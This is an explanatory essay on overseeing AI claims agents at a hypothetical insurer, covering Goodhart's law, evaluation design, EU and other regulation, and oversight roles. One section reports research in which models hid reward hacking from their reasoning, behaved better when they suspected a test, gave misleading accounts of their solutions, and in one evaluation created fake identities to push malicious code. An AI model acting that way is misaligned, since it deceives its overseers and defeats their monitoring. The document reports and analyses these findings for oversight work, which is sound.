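Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart said that an observed statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) credits Strathern with the more popular version, which says that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen. Each involves pursuing a goal through a *proxy*, a number that stands in for the goal.

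*Regressional* Goodhart comes from noise. A proxy usually equals the goal plus some error, so picking the highest score also selects for lucky errors. Suppose the insurer tests ten versions of its assessment agent on the same 200 claims, and all ten have a true error rate of 5%. Each version gets 10 claims wrong on average, but the best of the ten will typically get only five or six wrong. The insurer would then install an agent that appears to have an error rate of 3% or less, when its real rate is 5%. Manheim and Garrabrant write that every inexact metric has this effect, but the insurer can correct for it by retesting the winner on new claims.

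*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when a proxy works in the usual range but fails outside it. One of Manheim and Garrabrant's examples is an instrument that reads too low when the wind exceeds the speed it was built for. The insurer might test the assessment agent on decisions with confidence scores between 60% and 95%, find that it makes fewer mistakes when it is more confident, and stop reviewing decisions with scores above 99%. Some of these may be refusals like the wedding photographer's, because the agent is very confident when a claim is for three times the income in the file.

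*Causal* Goodhart occurs when someone changes the proxy without changing what made it informative. Perhaps refusals with long explanations are more often correct, because complete documents give the agent more to explain and a better basis for deciding. If engineers then, in good faith, instruct the agent to write long explanations for every claim, its decisions will not improve, and reviewers will no longer be able to use length to find the weak ones.

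In *adversarial* Goodhart, someone whose goals differ from those of the metric's designer exploits the metric. Colonial officials in Hanoi paid a bounty for rat tails, so rat catchers cut off the tails and released the rats to breed. Similarly, if engineers reward an assessment agent for having few refusals overturned, it might learn to omit from its summary anything that would make a reviewer disagree.

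In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which optimizing a metric further achieves nothing, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that the outcome depends on how often the metric is very far from the goal it stands in for. If such extreme errors are relatively common, further optimization can make things worse. An insurer seldom knows how common they are in its own metrics, so it shouldn't assume that optimizing a flawed one will only waste time.

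### When the reasoning no longer mentions the shortcut

A small Google training run, not part of any production model, shows how a metric can improve while the behaviour behind it gets worse. The run penalised reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task as intended. The penalty also affected the reasoning that the model wrote while it worked. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes the run, and Cheng (2026) quotes the main figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

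Over the run, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. An overseer who tracked only the words would have wrongly reported a great success. If the number of shortcuts grew by the same 26%, then for every 1,000 at the start there were 1,260 at the end, and unmentioned shortcuts rose from 112 to about 459.

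In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible for grading, the frequency of such words stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop, although it comes from one small experiment.

Leaving the reasoning unscored may not be enough to keep it reliable. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, a research note on models in toy environments, reports that penalising a model for admitting in its final answer that it had cheated also removed the admission from its reasoning. Before relying on reasoning that shows no sign of cheating, an overseer should ask what the developer penalised during training. If the developer penalised admissions of cheating in either the final answer or the reasoning, their absence is poor evidence that the model did not cheat.

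### Models that suspect a test

A test score is useful only if the model behaves the same way outside the test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings, in 96% of episodes of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. The same news report states that OpenAI's agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told they were being monitored.

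The model did not necessarily behave differently in every episode counted in the 96% figure. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, distinguishes noticing a test from *evaluation invariance*, which means behaving the same whether or not one suspects a test. An overseer needs evaluation invariance, and could accept a model that always noticed tests if it had this property. Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2 partly measure the effect of noticing. In 43% of transcripts, evidence from inside the model linked its sense of being tested to a concrete choice, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether those choices were better or worse as a result, or by how much. Without that estimate, nobody can use the 43% to correct a safety score.

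A crude way to estimate the effect is to tell the model that it is being tested and see what changes. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) did this in an artificial environment that tempted models to cheat. Adding one line that described the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. A tester who saw only the 7% would have underestimated the model's cheating without the line by a factor of almost five. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, since it took a couple of days and this comparison used only one environment.

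The uncertainty affects safety judgements. During an AISI evaluation, an agent using Mythos 5 created fake identities to push malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the cause was better training or awareness of being evaluated.

Bad behaviour in a test is easier to interpret than good behaviour, so a failure deserves more weight than a pass. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) advise evaluators to count bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, they found that Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for believing that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would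 harm real people.

The insurer can reduce the problem by mixing its 200 test claims into the normal queue, in the same format as real ones. It can then compare the agents' error rate on the test claims with the rate its examiners find in live claims. If the live rate is much higher, the test understates the agents' errors, either because the agents recognise the test claims or because those claims are too easy.

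### Measuring the reviewers

Organisations also use metrics to check whether their human reviewers are paying attention. The software automatically records the usual ones, such as override rates, approval times and the number of alerts, but a given value of any of them has at least two possible explanations.

Suppose the insurer's reviewers check 150 refusals of lost-earnings claims a week. In March, 50 of the 150 are wrong and the reviewers catch 80% of those, so they overturn 40. By September they overturn only 12. The agents may have improved, as the director hopes, or the reviewers may be tired and missing more errors.

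| Per week in September | The agents have improved | The reviewers have stopped looking |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals | 15 | 50 |
| Share the reviewers catch | 80% | 24% |
| Refusals overturned | 12 | 12 |
| Wrong refusals that remain | 3 | 38 |
| Planted errors caught, out of 20 | about 16 | about 5 |

The director can tell which is true only from the last row. The register already provides for 20 planted errors a month, which is a small number but enough to distinguish a catch rate of 80% from one of 24%. The director can then estimate the number of wrong refusals by dividing the number of overturned refusals by the catch rate, which gives 12 / 0.8 = 15 or 12 / 0.24 = 50. The estimate assumes that reviewers rarely overturn a correct refusal and that the planted errors are about as hard to spot as real ones.

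The second assumption is harder to satisfy. If every planted error is a wrong sum, a perfect catch rate doesn't measure whether reviewers catch errors caused by average income. The examiners could instead take real claims that the insurer once wrongly refused and change the names and dates. They should scatter these claims through the month. If the claims always came on the first Monday, reviewers could pass by being careful only that day, much as a model can do well on a benchmark it recognises. The examiners should also scatter the claims through each shift, since Anthropic's testers refused a planted command less often late in a session. Reviewers can know that some claims are planted without knowing which.

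A reviewer who overturned everything would catch all 20 errors. The examiners therefore need to plant some correct refusals that look doubtful and count how many the reviewers overturn. They also need to keep every planted claim away from the payment agent.

Other metrics of oversight have similar problems.

| What changes | Reassuring explanation | Worrying explanation | What tells them apart |
|---|---|---|---|
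| Reviewers approve faster | The screen now shows the right evidence | They sign without reading | Catch rates on planted errors, fast against slow reviews |
| The monitor raises fewer alerts | The agents cause fewer problems | Someone raised the threshold, or the monitor has failed | Test alarms and a log of threshold changes |
| Reviewers disagree with one another less | The rules have become clearer | They all copy the agent's recommendation | Some decisions made before they see the recommendation |

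Very short approval times are a clear warning that reviewers aren't checking properly, since nobody can check a year of bank statements in ten seconds. But long times prove little, because the reviewer may have left the claim open while doing something else. A rule that every review must last at least three minutes would remove the warning without making reviewers read the documents.

The alert count can be even more misleading. At Bhopal, a monthly chart of temperature alarms would have made raising the alarm threshold look harmless.

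### A procedure for choosing metrics

The insurer can choose and maintain its metrics in four steps.

1. **Write down the claim that the metric supports.** As with safety performance indicators, the test is whether a bad value would make the claim false. If nobody can name a decision that would change with the number, the insurer should drop it. A metric that has simply never triggered is different, because it may be guarding against something rare.
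2. **Pair it with a measure that would expose gaming.** The second measure should get worse if someone improves the first without improving what it stands for.
3. **Keep some checks out of training and bonuses.** The engineers should never see a reserved set of test claims, and no reviewer's pay should depend on planted errors. The reserve also wears out. If the insurer uses it to choose between ten versions of an agent, the winner's score is partly luck, and the examiners need new claims.
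4. **Add inquiries that have no predefined answer.** These include reading whole cases and talking to reviewers and claimants.

For the second step, the insurer's pairs might look like this.

| Metric | Claim it supports | Paired measure |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to a decision | Claimants get their money quickly | Error rate in the examiners' random sample |
| Share of refusals overturned | The agents refuse few valid claims | Share of planted errors the reviewers catch |
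| Shortcuts mentioned in the agents' reasoning | The agents do the work as intended | Shortcuts the examiners find by comparing files with original documents |
| Score on the 200 test claims | The agents decide live claims correctly | Error rate on live claims |

A pair can fail together, as the first one would if the examiners relied on the same income box as the agents.

That is the reason for the fourth step. Once a month, an examiner could follow ten claims from the first document to the payment or refusal and telephone the claimants. On the phone, the photographer could explain in about a minute that she earns most of her money in summer. Interviewers could ask reviewers which errors they correct without recording them and which parts of the file they no longer trust. The interviewers should come from outside the claims department, because reviewers may not want to tell their manager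 that they skim.

Reading individual cases can also correct a score that looks too good. In peralice's wider set of tests, Fable 5.2 cheated in almost none of the environments. When an automated grader flagged some of its solutions, the model's explanations were so convincing that peralice first suspected a bug in the grader. A closer look showed that the numbers in the model's descriptions of its solutions differed slightly from those in its code, and that the difference mattered.

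### The case for numbers

For much of the insurer's work, though, judgement without numbers is worse. Leveson, who distrusts calculated probabilities, also describes how unreliable intuition about risk is. People notice evidence that supports what they already think. They judge an event more likely if examples come to mind easily, so news coverage shapes their fears. They find it easier to imagine a sudden, dramatic cause than a slow accumulation, and they avoid thinking about risks that conflict with other pressing goals. After one widely reported fraud, the insurer's managers might worry about false claims for months and overlook a steady rise in wrong refusals. Ten telephone calls cannot reveal that rise either, and the claimants most willing to talk may not be typical.

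With numbers, people can also agree on a limit in advance, such as the insurer's 3%, which is harder to dispute than a promise to act if things get "serious".

The reply is weaker when the harm is rare or the system is new. A calculated probability then depends just as much on judgement, but the judgement is hidden in the assumptions. Leveson cites studies in which different groups estimated very different accident frequencies for the same system.

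The insurer can therefore use statistics to judge wrong refusals, which happen every week, and use hazard analysis and tests of its safeguards to assess the risk of a mass leak of medical records. Koopman and Widen similarly want self-driving cars to satisfy several criteria, including industry safety standards and limits on shifting risk to vulnerable people, so that a good average cannot excuse a failure on another criterion.

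Reviewers will sometimes report problems that the metrics don't show. If the overall error rate stays at 2% but three reviewers separately mention odd refusals of freelancers' claims, the insurer shouldn't dismiss their concerns because the rate is steady. The examiners should check a sample of freelancers' claims against the bank statements.

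## What laws and regulators require people to oversee

If the insurer operates in the European Union, the wedding photographer can already ask for a person to reconsider a refusal that the agents made alone. No law clearly requires the insurer to find out how many other people it refused for the same reason. The AI Act will require more monitoring of some systems from December 2027 at the earliest, but that requirement may never apply to the insurer's claims agents.

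### Four articles of the AI Act

The Act divides duties between the *provider*, which develops a system (or has it developed) and sells it or puts it into service under its own name, and the *deployer*, which uses it. The main oversight rules cover only high-risk systems. Some are safety components of regulated products, and others serve sensitive purposes listed in an annex to the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring.

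Article 14 covers the people who oversee a high-risk system while it runs. The provider must design the system so that they can understand its limits, interpret its outputs, override any output and stop the system safely. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, though the article does not require anyone to measure whether awareness helps. Most of these abilities concern one output at a time. Overseers must also be able to detect "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance", which could include a rising error rate, but the article does not specify an error rate or a sample for measuring it.

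Article 26 requires the deployer to choose overseers who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system according to the provider's instructions, keep its logs for at least six months, and make sure that any input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative. If it has reason to think the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) point out in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that most of these are duties of care, so a deployer must guarantee that monitoring exists but not that nobody will come to harm. They read the duty to suspend use as absolute.

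Article 72 comes closest to requiring systemic oversight. It requires the provider of a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on how the system performs throughout its lifetime and to check that it still meets the Act's requirements. Where relevant, the provider must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems, which Articles 14 and 26 do not mention.

Article 55 requires the developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test those models (including with simulated attacks), assess and reduce systemic risks across the EU, report serious incidents, and protect the models from theft and tampering. "Systemic risk" here means a risk that is specific to highly capable models and can spread widely through the products and services built on them, so a gap in error rates between an insurer's freelance and salaried claimants would not normally qualify.

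### What applies now

In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems. Its stated reason was that technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Provision | Who has the duty | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Article 14, overseeing a system in use | Provider | 2 December 2027 for listed uses, 2 August 2028 for products |
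| Article 26, running a system | Deployer | The same two dates |
| Article 72, monitoring over a system's lifetime | Provider | Formally since 2 August 2026, in practice with the rules above |
| Article 55, systemic risk | Developer of the model | Since 2 August 2025 |

The Omnibus did not postpone Article 72, but the article has little to apply to for now because it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define "high-risk" were postponed. The Omnibus also dropped a planned binding template for providers' monitoring plans. Instead, the European Commission will publish guidance with a voluntary template by September 2027.

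The *Digital Omnibus on AI* amends the transitional rules so that a high-risk system in service before its date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. If the insurer's system were high-risk, it could keep the box for average income into the 2030s without coming under Article 26, but replacing the box with full bank statements in 2028 might bring the whole system under the Act. A company in that position has a reason to leave a bad design alone or, more usefully, to repair it before December 2027.

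### The right to a human decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018 and covers systems whether or not they are high-risk. Its Article 22 protects people from decisions that rest *solely* on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. A company may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if EU or national law authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or on consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. A fully automated decision may use health data only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. The photographer's claim includes medical records of her injury, so the contract alone would not permit a fully automated decision.

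Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a company could try to avoid it by having an employee sign every decision. Under guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities, token involvement is not enough, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the result. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. By the same reasoning, Article 22 would probably still apply to the insurer if its reviewer approved whatever the assessment agent recommended.

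The EDPS lists twelve mistaken assumptions about oversight of automated decisions. Its list is practical advice rather than legal interpretation.

| Subject | Mistaken assumptions |
|---|---|
| The technology | It will run only in the conditions its designers expected; it will hand unusual cases to a person |
| People and technology together | Automation does not influence human judgement; a decision is not automated if a person supervises it; operators have the authority to decide; a person and a machine together do better; operators have the means to override; explanations improve oversight; oversight makes up for a system's faults |
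| The people | They know what to do; they are able to do it; they have fitting intentions |

Several of these assumptions failed together in Poland's employment service. From 2014 to 2019, an algorithm sorted job seekers into three categories that determined how much help they received. Advisers could override it, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance, and some local managers discouraged or banned overrides. Less obviously, the assumption about explanations can also fail. In a 2021 experiment with 220 clinicians, those who saw a wrong treatment recommendation with an easily understood explanation chose the right treatment significantly less often.

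The list covers only real-time oversight, which leaves out much of the insurer's problem. Even if a company corrected all twelve assumptions and had excellent reviewers, reviewers who read a random 4% of claims would see only two of the 50 extra errors each week. One of the cases the EDPS uses does involve more than single decisions. In 2020 the English exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to set grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. An external advisory group could not change how Ofqual applied the algorithm. The group lacked authority over the rule for setting grades, and authority over individual grades would not have made up for that.

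### Catastrophes in California, shared models in the UK

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, also regulates developers of the most capable models, but relies more on disclosure than Article 55 does. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the figure at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a safety framework, which must cover the possibility that a model circumvents oversight. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of their models. All developers of such models must report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days.

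SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. This excludes harm that accumulates across many incidents. If an insurer wrongly refused 50 claims of €9,000 every week, its claimants would lose about €23 million a year. If a hundred insurers had the same fault, their claimants would together lose more than €2 billion a year, but in small, separate amounts. SB 53 was not written to cover such harm, and it would be unfair to call that a defect, but a law on "catastrophic risk" does not necessarily cover large harms in general.

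The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) is considering whether to oversee the whole market as well as individual firms. In July 2026 it published *The Mills Review* by Sheldon Mills (2026), on AI in retail financial services. According to Kirk, Toms and colleagues (2026), in *FCA's Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services*, the review considers the UK's existing principles a credible basis for regulating AI but concludes that the FCA can no longer supervise only firm by firm. The law firm A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* explains that if many firms rely on similar models, data and infrastructure, they may all behave alike and fail together. One of the seven recommendations the FCA lists is to strengthen "system-wide coordination and oversight". The recommendations are proposals to the FCA's board and do not yet bind anyone.

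Reed and colleagues describe how this could happen without collusion. Agents trained on overlapping data can converge on the same strategy, faster and more strongly than human traders. Regulators' tools for keeping the financial system stable were designed for human failures, and a UK parliamentary committee has asked for stress tests specific to AI. The hiring data described earlier support the general worry. Applicants to employers that shared one vendor's software were rejected everywhere more often than chance would predict.

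Existing law deals better with outages than with mistakes repeated across firms that use the same model. The EU's DORA regulation treats important technology suppliers to financial firms as critical infrastructure, and the UK has a similar regime. An outage in a supplier's model is obvious to every insurer within minutes, but no single insurer can tell when the model is rejecting the same freelancers everywhere.

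### Why correcting cases may not correct a system

Legal scholars were debating the oversight of single cases and whole systems long before AI agents existed. In 1974 Jerry Mashaw published *The Management Side of Due Process*, about American welfare programmes that decided large numbers of claims. Courts had responded to unfair decisions by requiring better hearings. Mashaw doubted that hearings could make mass decisions accurate, fair and prompt, and argued that due process should also include a quality control system that helps an agency find its errors and correct their causes.

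Evelyn Douek made a related argument about social media in *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (2022). She argues that the important choices come when a platform designs its rules and software and decides which kinds of error to tolerate, before the rulings on individual posts and the appeals that people tend to think of as moderation. Her proposals include separating the staff who enforce the rules from those with commercial interests, and requiring platforms to publish plans and report on whether they followed them.

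In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies. He concluded that people cannot do what most of these policies expect of them, and that promising human oversight makes flawed algorithms look acceptable. He proposes institutional oversight instead, in two stages. An agency would first have to show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision and provide evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then review that justification, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with democratic approval.

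Put together, their case against relying on individual review has four premises:

1. Many people who are wronged never complain, and those who do are not typical.
2. Correcting a decision leaves its cause in place.
3. Some faults do not show in a single case.
4. Reviewers often fail even when the fault does show.

**Complaints** are the best supported of the four. KFF, an American health research organisation, found that people appealed fewer than 1% of the claims refused by insurers on the federal health insurance marketplace in 2023. Many of those refusals were presumably correct, so the figure does not show how many wrongly refused people never appeal, but the number could be large. A system can also become less equal when some groups appeal less often than others. Suppose again that all 200 of the hypothetical insurer's weekly errors are refusals, that ordinary claimants appeal half of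 theirs and people with irregular incomes appeal a tenth, and that every appeal succeeds.

| Average per week | Ordinary claims | Irregular incomes |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals | 135 | 65 |
| Corrected on appeal | 67.5 | 6.5 |
| Left uncorrected | 67.5 | 58.5 |
| Error rate before appeals | 1.5% | 6.5% |
| Error rate after appeals | 0.75% | 5.85% |

People with irregular incomes are about four times as likely as others to suffer a wrong decision before appeals, and almost eight times as likely afterwards. Appeals are worth having because they help 74 people a week, but an insurer that relied on them alone would widen the relative gap. If both groups appealed equally often, the ratio would stay the same.

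Whether an appeal addresses the cause of a wrong decision depends on what happens afterward. A court can strike down a rule for everyone it affects, and the insurer could send each overturned refusal to the engineers who designed the file. Without a route like these, Mashaw is right that the next claimant faces the same rule.

The premise that a single case cannot reveal a problem is true of differences between groups, but less true of a bad rule. A reviewer who compares the photographer's bank statements with her file can see, without a second case, what is wrong with using an average month. The stakes also differ between Douek's setting and the insurer's. A platform may reasonably accept some wrongly deleted posts to remove more threats, but an insurer that owes somebody €9,000 cannot justify keeping it by pointing to faster decisions for others.

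The evidence on approval fatigue supports Green's argument only for high volumes of requests. It does not show that people fail when they receive a few well-chosen cases and the right documents. Institutional review can also fail. A cabinet committee approved a submission for Robodebt that did not mention averaging. Green's public stage might have drawn out the objections that officials kept internal, but it would also have depended on somebody disclosing the method.

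The premises therefore justify requiring more than individual review, but not abolishing it. *Binary Governance* (2019), Margot Kaminski's analysis of the GDPR, defends combining individual rights with governance of the whole system. Individual rights can correct errors, and she argues that they also respect people's dignity and force decision-makers to justify themselves. System-wide governance is better at finding bias and widespread error, but it often relies on cooperation between regulators and companies, and the people affected provide a check on that cooperation. Besides granting individual rights, the GDPR requires an impact assessment before a company uses extensive automated evaluation to make serious decisions about people.

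### What averages leave out

If the insurer halved its error rate to 1%, it would still decide 100 claims wrongly every week, more than 5,000 a year, and each of those claimants would have the same right to the money as before. The photographer's claim rests on her contract, so a better average doesn't change what the insurer owes her. Anyone who proposes to replace appeals with statistics has to explain why she should go without that money because other people's claims are decided more accurately.

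Appeals can also bring in facts that the organisation never thought to collect. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard Australian welfare appeals, ruled in several Robodebt cases that averaged income did not prove a debt. This was the scheme's central fault, but the government did not abandon averaging until more than two years later. The department could have appealed to a higher and more public body, but it did not, and it continued to apply averaging to everyone else. The episode supports both individual and system-level oversight, because the appeals found a fault that official reviews had missed but changed almost nothing, since the department had no duty to reconsider the rule in response.

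The most practical objection to systemic duties is that they can turn into paperwork, and Reed and colleagues raise it against the AI Act. A regulator can check that a company ran tests, filled in documents and reported incidents without judging whether any of this made people safer.

They also describe an incentive to monitor little, because thorough monitoring creates evidence against the company, and one finding of bias could reveal breaches of several laws at once. A company that monitors little can plead ignorance. The insurer faces this choice about its 6.5% error rate. Under Article 26, a deployer's duty to suspend a system begins when it has *reason to consider* that the system presents a risk, and an insurer that never takes a sample might never have such a reason.

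A law could weaken that incentive by specifying the measurement, for example an error rate for each large group of claimants, calculated from original documents every quarter. An inspector could then draw a fresh sample and see whether the figures agree, a check that is much harder to pass with paperwork alone. It would also help to treat companies more leniently when they find, report and repair a fault themselves. The UK's privacy regulator already considers self-reporting when setting penalties.

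### What the insurer must watch

The insurer first has to work out whether its claims system is high-risk. The Act's list includes AI for assessing risk and setting prices in life and health insurance but does not mention claims, so on a plain reading it does not cover an agent that decides claims for lost earnings. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) uses broader wording, treating a customer service agent as high-risk if it is part of "credit/insurance decisions". The narrower reading fits the text of the law better, and *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) also notes that most agents are not necessarily high-risk. But the system would be on the list if the insurer reused the income figure to price health cover.

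| What people could watch | Duties today | Further duties from December 2027 if the system is high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Single refusals | Human intervention on request, if the agents decided alone | Trained overseers who can override and stop the system |
| The error gap between income groups | No explicit duty | Monitoring that follows the provider's instructions; data on performance over time |
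| What the agents pass to one another | No explicit duty | Analysis of interaction with other AI systems, "where relevant" |
| The assumption about average income | An impact assessment, which may or may not question it | Relevant and representative input data |

Insurance law also covers some AI that is not high-risk. In 2025 the EU's insurance authority, EIOPA, advised national supervisors to expect proportionate governance of such AI, including human oversight. Financial law would matter for a high-risk system too, because Article 26 treats a financial institution as having met its monitoring duty if it follows its sector's governance rules. Those rules and the supervisor would determine whether anyone measures error rates by income group.

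The insurer therefore has no explicit duty to sample accepted claims, compare freelancers with salaried employees, or find out whether its competitors refuse the same people. Irregular income is not in itself a protected ground under EU discrimination law. But if a gap between freelancers and employees mainly disadvantaged women or an ethnic minority, it could amount to indirect discrimination, and the insurer would need to know about it.

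The Omnibus has made that easier to investigate, because its new Article 4a lets companies use sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect and correct serious bias, even in systems that are not high-risk. Companies must protect the data, delete it afterwards and show that other data, including invented data, would not be enough. To meet that last condition, the insurer could argue that pairs of invented claims miss a gap caused by seasonal work. But Article 4a states that it does not oblige companies to look for bias in systems like the insurer's.

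### What stays unclear for several agents

The Act regulates "AI systems" and does not define "agent". According to Nannini and colleagues, the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specific to agents by early 2026. The insurer's three agents could count as one system or three, which affects who must look for the fault.

If the three agents are one system, the exchange between the intake and assessment agents is internal to it, and the provider must make the whole system accurate and open to oversight. If they are three systems, each could meet the requirements separately while the claimant still receives a wrong refusal. The Act also exempts some systems on its high-risk list that only do preparatory work. An intake agent that condenses bank statements into one figure might qualify, although that is the step where June's earnings disappear. The exemption does not cover systems that profile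 people, and nobody has settled whether averaging someone's income counts as profiling.

The division between provider and deployer is also unclear. An insurer that buys a finished claims system is a deployer. An insurer that connects three agents itself, using another company's model, may also be the provider of the resulting system and have the duties in Articles 14 and 72. The company that trained the model has separate duties and may know nothing about insurance claims. Reed and colleagues conclude that no single participant in such a chain has complete information, and that rules placing the whole burden on the final user make it responsible for risks it may be unable to see.

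Agents also change after a company assesses them, or meet conditions the assessment did not cover. Gardhouse and colleagues give the example of a vending machine that Anthropic's model Claude ran in the company's offices. A later version, in which a second agent acted as chief executive, did much better there, but the same system lost over $1,000 and gave away a games console at the *Wall Street Journal*. The Act assumes that a system's risks stay fairly stable once it is in use. Nannini and colleagues argue that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. If so, a company can use such an agent lawfully only if it keeps logs that make changes traceable.

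Only Article 72's clause on other AI systems comes close to covering interactions with other companies' agents, and it binds providers of high-risk systems and applies "where relevant". A claimant's personal agent that negotiates with the intake agent would probably be relevant, but the insurer can test only its own side. Nannini and colleagues advise providers to begin with an inventory of an agent's external actions, the data it sends and receives, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. The insurer already has part of this in its map of who sends what to whom. It should add outside agents as they appear, because a regulator who later asks which of them influenced a refusal will need a record made at the time.

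## Dividing the work between engineering and governance

If the AI Act covers the insurer's claims agents, it will require competent overseers with authority, but it won't specify which employee has to act when freelancers' claims go wrong. An engineer could change what the file contains, the claims director could suspend refusals, and a regulator could order either step. They work from different evidence and at different speeds, and the fault with average incomes could persist because each leaves it to someone else.

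### One fault, two kinds of work

Safety engineering looks for how a system causes harm and changes the design to prevent it. Governance assigns duties and powers, and enforces them. Here is how each would deal with the higher error rate among people with irregular incomes.

| | Safety engineering | Governance |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | The route June's earnings take from bank statement to refusal | The insurer's duties to each claimant and to groups of claimants |
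| Evidence it accepts | Logs, and test claims run with and without full statements | Error rates by group, complaints, contracts, audit reports |
| Who acts | The lead engineer | The claims director, the board, a regulator or a court |
| Speed | Days or weeks, once someone approves the work | Hours for the director, months or years for a regulator or court |
| What it tends to miss | People the insurer has already refused, and whether anyone will act on a finding | The cause, if no report or complaint describes it |

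The engineers have the better explanation, because their tests showed that most wrong refusals of freelancers' claims disappear once the assessment agent is given full bank statements. But the repair will slow decisions and increase what the insurer pays out, and an engineer rarely has the authority to impose that on a profitable product. Carlucci and colleagues found that AI companies' public frameworks do not name anyone able to pause a system. Quietly correcting the file would also leave closed the claims of the 500 or so people wrongly refused in the previous ten weeks.

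A regulator can halt the refusals but may never see the fault, because it relies largely on what the insurer reports, and an overall error rate of 2% gives it little reason to look further. Even if it learned of the 6.5%, it might order more training for the reviewers, who would then check claims more carefully against the same average income.

Engineers can make their findings usable by stating a hazard as a limit, such as at most 3% wrong decisions for any group. A director can act on that without understanding the messages between agents. Claims and compliance staff should send the engineers every overturned refusal with the claimant's explanation, because the logs don't record that a wedding photographer earns most of her money in summer.

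### Two overseers who wait for each other

Gaube and colleagues offer a template for assigning the work. The first part describes the task, including its goals and risks, the AI system, the people who use it and the organisation around them. The second part covers the same points for oversight, including what each overseer is competent and authorised to do. The last part describes how overseers monitor the system, assess risk, decide and intervene. An organisation fills in the template for each layer of oversight it is responsible for. The entries are roles, so one person can hold several.

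They tried the template on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, applicants record video answers, and software transcribes them and scores each applicant from 0 to 100. Poor audio causes transcription errors, particularly for applicants whose first language isn't English, and these errors can lower their scores. Filling in the template revealed that two designated overseers might each leave the task to the other.

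In the completed form, a hiring manager checks individual applicants, a technician watches scores across groups, and a compliance officer judges whether reported problems are unfair. The technician and the compliance officer are each allowed to stop the software at their own discretion. If scores for non-native speakers fall, the technician might wait for a ruling on fairness while the compliance officer waits for a technical diagnosis.

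A second overseer can make things worse. Suppose one person working alone would act on 90% of serious warnings. If two people share the job and each independently acts on only 60%, then 84% of serious warnings (1 − 0.4²) get a response from at least one of them. The pair does better than the single overseer only if each acts on more than about 68%.

The insurer can avoid this by giving one person a duty to act and another the power to step in after a deadline.

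| Role | Must act when | Can do without asking | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | The documents support a refused claim | Overturn the refusal | Report a repeated error to the head of claims quality the same day |
| Head of claims quality | 11 or more of 200 sampled decisions about people with irregular incomes are wrong, or reviewers report a pattern | Order a larger sample | Alert the claims director within a day |
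| Claims director | An alert arrives | Suspend automated decisions on that type of claim | Instruct the lead engineer within a day |
| Lead engineer | The director suspends a type of claim | Change the file and the agents' instructions | Send the new version to the examiners for testing |
| Compliance officer | The director has not answered an alert within two days | Suspend automated decisions in the director's place | Inform the board and, where the law requires it, the regulator |

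Gaube and colleagues found that useful answers required people who know the task, people who know the technology and people who know governance and ethics. The insurer should therefore not leave the form to its compliance department. The four trials show that the template can expose a gap on paper, but they did not test whether organisations that use it prevent more harm.

### Who can restrict the system

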